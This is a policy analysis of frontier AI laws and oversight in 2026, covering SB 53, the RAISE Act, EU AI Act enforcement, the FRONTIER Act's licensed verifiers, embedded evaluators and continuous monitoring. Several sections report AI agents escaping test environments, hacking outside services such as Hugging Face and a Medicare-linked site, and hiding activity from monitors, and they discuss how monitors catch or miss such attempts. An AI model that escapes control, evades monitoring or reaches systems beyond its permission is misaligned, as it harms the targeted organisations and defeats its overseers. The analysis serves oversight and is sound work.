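California's frontier statute, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous capability, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it uses outside assessors. If the company changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers have lighter reporting duties.

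SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a mass-casualty weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

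The statute requires the framework to address risks from models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour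 and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would be reportable only under the category of deception. OpenAI's agents escaped their environment, but the company could argue that they exploited technical flaws and did not deceive anyone. The state could answer that agents that hide their activity from monitors are deceiving the people who run them, but it would still have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The statute may therefore not have required a report of the break-in, even though it was written partly because of fears about loss of control and this is the best-known example.

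New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version follows SB 53 closely. The main differences are a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this prohibition.

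Illinois's SB 315 requires annual outside audits from 2028, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act does. California took a more gradual step in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405, which prepare for independent checks of AI safety and for oversight of the people who carry them out.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns labels on AI-generated content and "high-impact" uses such as medicine and lending, but Article 32 applies to systems trained with very large amounts of compute. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a risk-management system that can monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. A government decree limits this class to systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology, and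 pose risks that significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. The last two conditions could leave very few systems in the class.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any. A fine that small would not deter a frontier developer. A ministry order to stop or correct a violation would matter more to a company that wants to keep selling in South Korea.

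China regulates generative AI through services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not apply to research and development that a company keeps from the Chinese public. They set no compute threshold or separate category for the most capable models, and their assessments deal largely with content. A laboratory could therefore train and use a very powerful model internally without being subject to the measures, though other Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data would still apply.

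Few other countries have relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, found them in fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The assessment would have missed private arrangements, but an entirely secret reporting system would be of limited use because companies need to know whom to contact.

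### How the duties compare

The table compares the four laws whose duties for frontier models go beyond audits.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | South Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Providers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers; heavier duties for large ones | Large frontier developers, mainly | Operators of systems above 10^26 operations that meet two further conditions |
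| Internal use | Disputed | Yes | Yes | No specific rule |
| Outside assessment | Yes under the Code, with exceptions | No general requirement; company must disclose its use of assessors | No general requirement; company must disclose its use of assessors | No requirement |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No fixed deadline |
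| Power to stop a model | Yes, on the EU market | No | No | Ministry can order an operator to stop a violation |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won |
| Date of effect | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

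The EU has by far the strongest sanctions. Its maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. California would need to prove hundreds of separate violations to reach a similar sum. But California's SB 53 is much clearer than the EU rules about unreleased models. This difference became important in 2026, because the most serious known incidents happened during internal testing.

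### European enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists the Commission's new powers: it can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. OpenAI and Anthropic had already briefed officials on their recent hacking incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

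The AI Office almost certainly sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents some of the providers. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, but a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests by 26 August, when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them.

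The Mondaq commentary divides the requests into two groups. The first went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and post-release monitoring. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Only the first group bears directly on catastrophic risk, so the figure of 30 companies overstates how many had to answer questions about it. Both groups are preliminary and may or may not lead to a formal investigation.

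The duty to report incidents was the first to be tested. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their restrictions and exploit flaws in the site. Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) summarises an investigation by four researchers, who counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents. The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when.

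In a second case, in May, OpenAI models under test got into RubyGems, a service through which programmers share code. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, the site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said that its agents had used the platform to reach the internet for harmless tasks and public information. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the company had filed no formal report, and adds that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. OpenAI could argue that a temporary freeze on registrations was not serious enough. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches makes this argument harder for a signatory, though it too covers only serious ones.

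On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, and which models were responsible. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their practices, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen, quoted by ECO, said that officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. No reporting deadline can solve the problem of companies not knowing, because the period starts only when the developer finds out.

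By late November, the Commission's only known enforcement steps against the two companies were requests for information. Virkkunen spoke that month of investigations as something the Commission could still open, although several news reports had already called the requests an investigation. According to Uuk, researchers and civil society groups wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to use the remaining powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the means to check those claims.

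Such checks require staff. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that enforcement began with a team of 36, and that European officials can now examine two of the strongest models through the EU's cybersecurity agency. But access may depend on decisions made outside the EU. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again.

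### Does the AI Act reach a model in testing?

In October, the inquiries became a dispute about the law's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was examining OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Euronews also reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. Because the models had caused the harm during tests, the companies might have a defence that the Act did not apply at all.

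This defence rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of AI models before their release on the market. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were already asking whether this exclusion meant the Act needed an update. Four members of the European Parliament argue that the rules do not apply during testing and leave Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, so his view carries some weight, though a court would look first at the wording.

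The structure of the Act supports the same reading. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment when something goes on the market. The Act defines a "provider" as a company that places a model on the market or puts it into service. If OpenAI never releases a particular research model, it is arguably not the provider of that model, in which case no one has obligations under Article 55 for it.

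The Commission has given two somewhat different answers. It told Soares that the duties last from the start of a model's large pretraining run until its retirement. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act would become applicable once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market. Only the first answer gives developers duties that could help prevent an escape, because under the second the duties begin after the model has escaped.

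The Act gives the Commission some support. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's "development", which would add little if the duties began only at release. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The break-in at Hugging Face happened outside the laboratory, but the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face. The exception therefore fits a trial of a driverless car on a public road better than an accidental break-in.

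A better argument may depend on which models were involved. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, the Hugging Face incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model. A research version of Sol would then be part of a model already on the market, even if the public never had access to it, and the exclusion for work before release would not apply. The argument is harder to make for the unreleased model, particularly if it came from a new pretraining run. The guidelines also do not bind the courts, which could decide that a heavily modified research version is a different model.

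*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. That seems right if an incident is reportable only when a released model took part. The next escape could involve only a new, unreleased model, which may be more dangerous because nobody outside the company has tested it. The EU could close this gap by stating that Article 55 applies from the start of a large training run, whatever the company plans to do with the model. Ordinary academic research would be unaffected because it rarely comes near the compute threshold.

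### Has anyone enforced SB 53?

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came in February 2026, about six weeks after the law took effect. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in any such model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

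As the allegation shows, SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal duties, so disputes about compliance are about what the company's own wording requires. It is easier to bring a case against a developer that writes precise commitments than one that writes vague ones. A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient commitment as long as it publishes its reasons. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and the office cannot use SB 53 to require a safeguard that the company never promised.

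24 Chasa's *OpenAI разкри нова атака на своя ИИ*, a Bulgarian news report based on Politico, says that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating the Hugging Face incident and that a coalition of attorneys general from Republican-led states was also looking into it. California's lawsuit followed in November. Any claim under SB 53 would probably need to show that OpenAI failed to follow its framework, made a false or misleading statement about its risks, or did not report an incident it had to. The last may be the weakest because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. If a court treated each of the 80 incidents Bonta cited as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $80 million.

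### Voluntary measures in Washington

The federal government has relied on cooperation instead. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to new models. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot by itself create a new duty for a private company, so access depends on the developer's agreement. A company that wants contracts or good relations with the government has reasons to agree. But access matters most when a test might delay a valuable product, and that is when the company has the least reason to agree.

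In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". On paper, the auditor commitment goes beyond what SB 53 requires, but the accord sets no penalty and signatories can leave.

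The accord might still have indirect legal effects. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring its promises could face a claim under American consumer law, which prohibits deceptive business practices. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both prohibitions cover only what a company says, so a signatory that openly abandoned the accord would probably not violate either.

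### Federal pre-emption

Congress may determine whether state laws like SB 53 last. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also displace state rules on a subject even where a company could obey both. Lawyers call this pre-emption. A federal law can act as a ceiling, which removes both stricter and weaker state rules, or as a floor, which lets states demand more.

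President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order does not cancel any state law, and each challenge needs a legal ground that a judge accepts, so a federal statute would be far more effective.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would pre-empt state frontier rules, even those stricter than its own. New York's 72-hour deadline could then disappear even if the federal one were longer. The bill would also add duties that California does not impose, such as assessments of the largest developers by independent verifiers, so it would not amount to deregulation. But the quality of the federal rules would matter much more, because no state could correct their omissions.

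Its supporters reasonably argue that a frontier developer trains one model for the whole country, so it has to satisfy every state at once. California and New York now have different incident deadlines, Illinois adds audits, and further states could write conflicting definitions of the same model. The federal government also has intelligence about foreign threats that no state can match. Opponents argue that states have already legislated while Congress has not. A federal ceiling would also be hard to raise later, because those who benefit from it would only have to block new legislation.

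Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to displace only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also expand incident reporting and set disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the bill, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

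Under a federal floor, it can be hard to decide which law is stricter. Suppose the federal law required incident reports within five days, with fines of up to $10 million. New York's 72-hour deadline would be shorter, but its fines would be much smaller, and its definition of an incident might be broader or narrower. A court could compare the two laws as a whole or provision by provision. Comparing them by provision would let New York keep its deadline, but companies would have to follow a mixture of federal and state rules. Trahan's bill could avoid years of litigation by specifying which method to use.

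The July bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so either version would have to be introduced in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but not enough to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster, or the two-thirds majorities required to override a presidential veto.

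## What would continuous monitoring involve, and who may do it?

Continuous monitoring, in the strict sense, means collecting evidence while a model is being trained or used and alerting someone who can intervene. Its purpose is to shorten the time a developer takes to notice an incident, which reporting deadlines do not limit. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, uses similar words for outsiders' repeated checks, which may be months apart. Live monitoring can allow someone to stop an incident in progress, and periodic checks can show whether that monitoring works.

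### What each monitor can see

Monitoring can cover training runs, the agents a developer uses internally, customers' use of a released model, and the security of the weights. The monitor may be the developer, an independent verifier licensed by the state, an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with standing access inside the company), or a government inspector. In the table below, the verifier's column describes a proposal and the embedded evaluator's column describes voluntary agreements.

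| | Developer | Independent verifier | Embedded evaluator | Government inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Every saved version of the model, with its transcripts and scores | Records, staff and systems, on request | Selected versions and transcripts at OpenAI; roughly what risk staff see at Anthropic | Documents and, in the EU, access to a model for evaluation |
| Internal agents | Actions, messages and written reasoning | Monitoring records and controls on internal use | Flagged behaviour and monitoring records | Risk summaries in California; the EU's reach is disputed |
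| Customers' use | Conversations, mostly through automated classifiers | Whatever is reasonably necessary for the assessment | Little or nothing; Anthropic excludes customer data | Aggregate figures; individual conversations normally require legal process |
| Security of weights | Access logs and unusual data transfers | Whether the security plan is adequate | Depends on the agreement; a minor subject so far | Descriptions of the protections |
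| How often | All the time | Reports at least every six months | Daily while the agreement lasts | Every three months in California; on request in the EU |
| Legal authority | Ownership, and contracts with users | FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | Contract | SB 53 and the EU AI Act |

Only the developer can watch everything as it happens. OpenAI describes learning to do this for models that work alone for long periods. After failures during limited internal use, it built new evaluations and began monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions, since steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that a developer has to combine tests before release with close monitoring and the ability to pause a model.

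The volume of activity makes continuous monitoring difficult. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million tasks a day, and ten of these involve a serious attempt to get around a restriction. A classifier that catches 90% of such attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary tasks would raise nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 84 staff hours a day. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce the number of alarms but miss more real attempts.

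An outsider who read transcripts at random would do far worse. In the same example, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts has only about a 10% chance of including a serious attempt. Outsiders can use their time better by testing the developer's monitor, for instance by inserting transcripts known to be bad and counting how many it flags. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and has preliminarily agreed to assess it again.

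Government inspectors currently see the least, and the FRONTIER Act would not send federal inspectors into companies. It would let an official order an extra assessment and read the verifier's unredacted report, so the government would get most of its information from the verifier.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The bill would require every very large frontier developer to retain an independent verification organisation. The verifier would assess the company's safety framework, its management, and how it monitors and responds to risks. The assessment would cover internal use as well as released models, so it would clearly apply to a model that never reaches customers, unlike the disputed provisions of the EU's AI Act.

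To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the applicant's tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem, and how it would keep up with new technology. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Verifiers would report their sources of funding and audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry.

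The bill leaves later regulations to define independence. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill and expects former engineers from major AI companies to help set up the verifiers. These engineers know where problems are likely to be, but many will own shares in their former employers or want to return to them. Banning them from owning such shares and requiring a waiting period before they return would probably remove the worst conflicts of interest without excluding most of the experts.

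The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require developers to give a verifier "timely access upon request" to unredacted materials, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the work. The sponsors promise stronger access in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which says the verifier could see unredacted records "at any time", but a court would apply the bill text. Under that text, the developer would learn from each request what the verifier is looking for, and "timely" could mean an hour or a week. The developer could also impose security and confidentiality rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. But the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, and a developer that unlawfully refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

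The verifier would judge whether the developer achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. If the chance were 10%, the expected loss would be $100 billion and it would fail. Estimates of that probability could easily differ by a factor of ten, and the estimate of benefits would probably draw on the company's own sales forecasts, which an expert in AI safety has no special ability to judge.

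The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit or delay unfavourable findings before the government saw them. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, including after an incident.

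The bill has a faster procedure for the worst cases. If a verifier determines that a model's poor safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the verifier makes that determination, so it could take weeks to decide without breaking this rule. Smaller companies would have no verifier, so the procedure would not cover their models, even equally dangerous ones.

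The bill's liability rules may make verifiers hesitate to raise an alarm. A licensed verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This should help recruit verifiers, since no small organisation could insure itself against damage on that scale. But the immunity applies to losses connected with a catastrophe that has happened, so it does not clearly protect a verifier whose false alarm costs a developer billions of dollars in delayed sales. Congress could correct this by giving the same protection to referrals made in good faith.

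The rules on losing a licence, however, give verifiers a good reason to look hard for problems. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if a verifier departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. The same would apply if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to adopt. That exception may also tempt verifiers to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. The threat of revocation will be less credible if only two or three verifiers exist, because removing one could leave a developer unable to comply with the law.

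The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to retain a verifier. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the first such licence followed three months after the rules, the duty to retain a verifier would begin around the end of March 2029, about 21 months after enactment. The first six-monthly report could arrive that September.

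### The annual compliance audit

The bill also requires an annual audit of all large frontier developers. The auditor checks only whether a company has followed its own published framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. A company that committed in its framework to one weak test before each release would pass the audit if it ran the test every time, but the verifier could still find its safeguards inadequate.

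A very large developer would need both. The auditor would not need a government licence, but would have to show technical competence and have no financial interest in the company. It would have access to unredacted records, though the developer could require it to read them on site and restrict note-taking. King compares the audit to checking that a student has answered the question, which takes much less work than judging the argument. The comparison is fair, and it suggests that the audit will be most useful for a company whose framework is already detailed.

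### Who would supervise the verifiers, and who would pay them?

Critics object that the bill barely creates the office in charge of all this. Its definition of the Under Secretary provides only that the Secretary of Commerce appoints the official. The bill does not require Senate approval of the appointment, and it provides no budget or special powers to hire technical experts. The fees it would collect from large developers cover only the cost of registering them. Yet this office would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, judge every verifier's plan, review incident reports and settle disputes about redactions. King notes that an earlier draft of the legislation authorised $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that develops tests for advanced AI.

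Supporters can reply that Congress normally provides money through separate spending laws, and that the office can be smaller because verifiers do the technical work. King also wants Congress to fund CAISI so that it can supply shared test methods while other officials make the legal decisions. These replies work reasonably well for routine tasks, but judging whether a verifier's methods are adequate takes roughly as much expertise as designing them. An office without experts would tend to approve whatever a plausible applicant proposed.

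The other common criticism is that developers would choose and pay their verifiers. The bill bans paying annual auditors based on the result, but it has no equivalent rule for verifiers and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. Even a fixed fee gives the verifier a reason to avoid offending a client that could hire someone else next year. The highest tier has roughly five companies, so losing one client might cost a verifier most of its income.

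King answers that verifiers would compete on reputation and lose their licences if their work was biased or shoddy. He argues that no developer would want a slow or incompetent verifier, or one that charged more. However, the customer is the company being assessed, which has at least as much reason to prefer a lenient verifier as a competent one. Competition would therefore improve speed and price, but rigour would depend mainly on the threat of losing a licence.

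American public companies also choose and pay their own auditors. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a separate board in 2002 to inspect audit firms, funded by a levy. This precedent suggests that payment by the client is tolerable when a strong supervisor checks the work, which makes the weak supervising office a more serious defect. Alternatively, developers could pay into a common fund and the government could assign verifiers. This would remove the verifiers' fear of losing a client, but also most of the competition that King values. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the verifiers' capacity and independence, so Congress would at least learn if the market was failing.

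### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Embedded evaluators can start work without waiting for a statute. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, which an outsider cannot assess by sending prompts to a model.

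Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work and Anthropic pays for it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice for judging whether Anthropic should release a profitable model, although its staff may still find technical faults.

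Anthropic's agreement with METR is stronger. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

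METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions. At the lowest level, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has this level of access while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's own conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish, which the lowest level does not provide.

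OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before publication. Agreements with assessors followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

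Each organisation has a limited task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. They will look for incentives to do so in training and for attempts in tests and internal use, and will examine whether monitors could detect the relevant reasoning.

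Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can review some of OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts and the raw written reasoning of several models, at least one of which is internal only. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power and devices. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about internal-only models. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

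Many researchers think that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessments are narrow in scope and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

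The restrictions matter because staff often know about problems that no document records. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule is partly justified because rumours are poor evidence, but it gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that could damage it most. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary admission of credible assessors, but says the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Early signs support his criticism. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had said OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a conclusion.

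Employees may also be afraid to talk. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, describes OpenAI's dismissal of three employees for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, such dismissals can discourage others from speaking. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but the July text does not protect an employee who does so from being fired.

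### Which monitor could have detected the 2026 incidents sooner?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR's August investigation described about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, with about 700 joining the attack.

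Only OpenAI's own live monitoring could have stopped the attack while it was happening. Hundreds of agents acted together for up to three days, so an automated system should have had many chances to detect the attack and stop it, provided it could pause the agents without waiting for a person. The attack began on a Saturday, when a small team of embedded evaluators would probably not have been at work, and a verifier reporting every six months would have been too slow. But either the evaluators or the verifier could have examined the test environment beforehand and found that agents could leave it, or that nobody would notice if they did.

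The problem was different in the four days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI had the records it needed, but first had to suspect that its own agents were responsible. A government office could have helped on 16 July by asking every frontier developer to search its logs for contact with Hugging Face. Such a request would take little effort, and the office would not need to know who was responsible. For it to work, the law would have to require developers to keep searchable records of their agents' outside connections.

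The Australian case took much longer to detect and report. OpenAI's agents gained access to a government website connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later, and took another 10 to 40 days to tell the Australian government, which it did on 10 September. The total delay was 84 days.

Better live monitoring could again have shortened the first part, especially if it flagged any connection to a government system as urgent. Once OpenAI knew on 20 July that agents had escaped one test in the Hugging Face incident, a search of earlier tests for similar behaviour might have found the Medicare access that month. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment for this purpose, and an embedded evaluator with broad access could have started looking without an order.

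No detection system could have shortened the second part, because OpenAI already knew. OpenAI may have spent some of this time establishing what had happened, and a mistaken warning can also do harm. But an incomplete warning is usually better than a complete one weeks later, because a government that hears early can secure its system and check for damage while the investigation continues. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline for incident reports could help if the access counted as a loss of control. But those reports go to the Under Secretary, and the bill's reporting section doesn't require anyone to warn the victim, so Australia might still have had to wait for someone in Washington to pass the news on.

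### Privacy, secrecy and dependence

Monitoring customers' use raises the hardest privacy questions. People discuss their health, work and relationships with AI models, and businesses enter confidential documents. Anthropic avoids the problem by excluding customer data from METR's access, but METR then cannot see how people misuse the model. The FRONTIER Act's access clause has no such exclusion. The Act lets companies remove personal information from the public version of a report, but the verifier can still read it.

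A law could reduce the intrusion by requiring the developer to search conversations with its own classifiers and give outsiders only totals and a sample with names removed. A verifier could also test the classifiers with artificial conversations. These methods are enough to judge whether safeguards work, but they cannot identify a particular criminal, for which police can seek a warrant. If a statute made private verifiers search customers' conversations and pass suspicious ones to the government, an American court might well treat this as a government search and apply constitutional limits.

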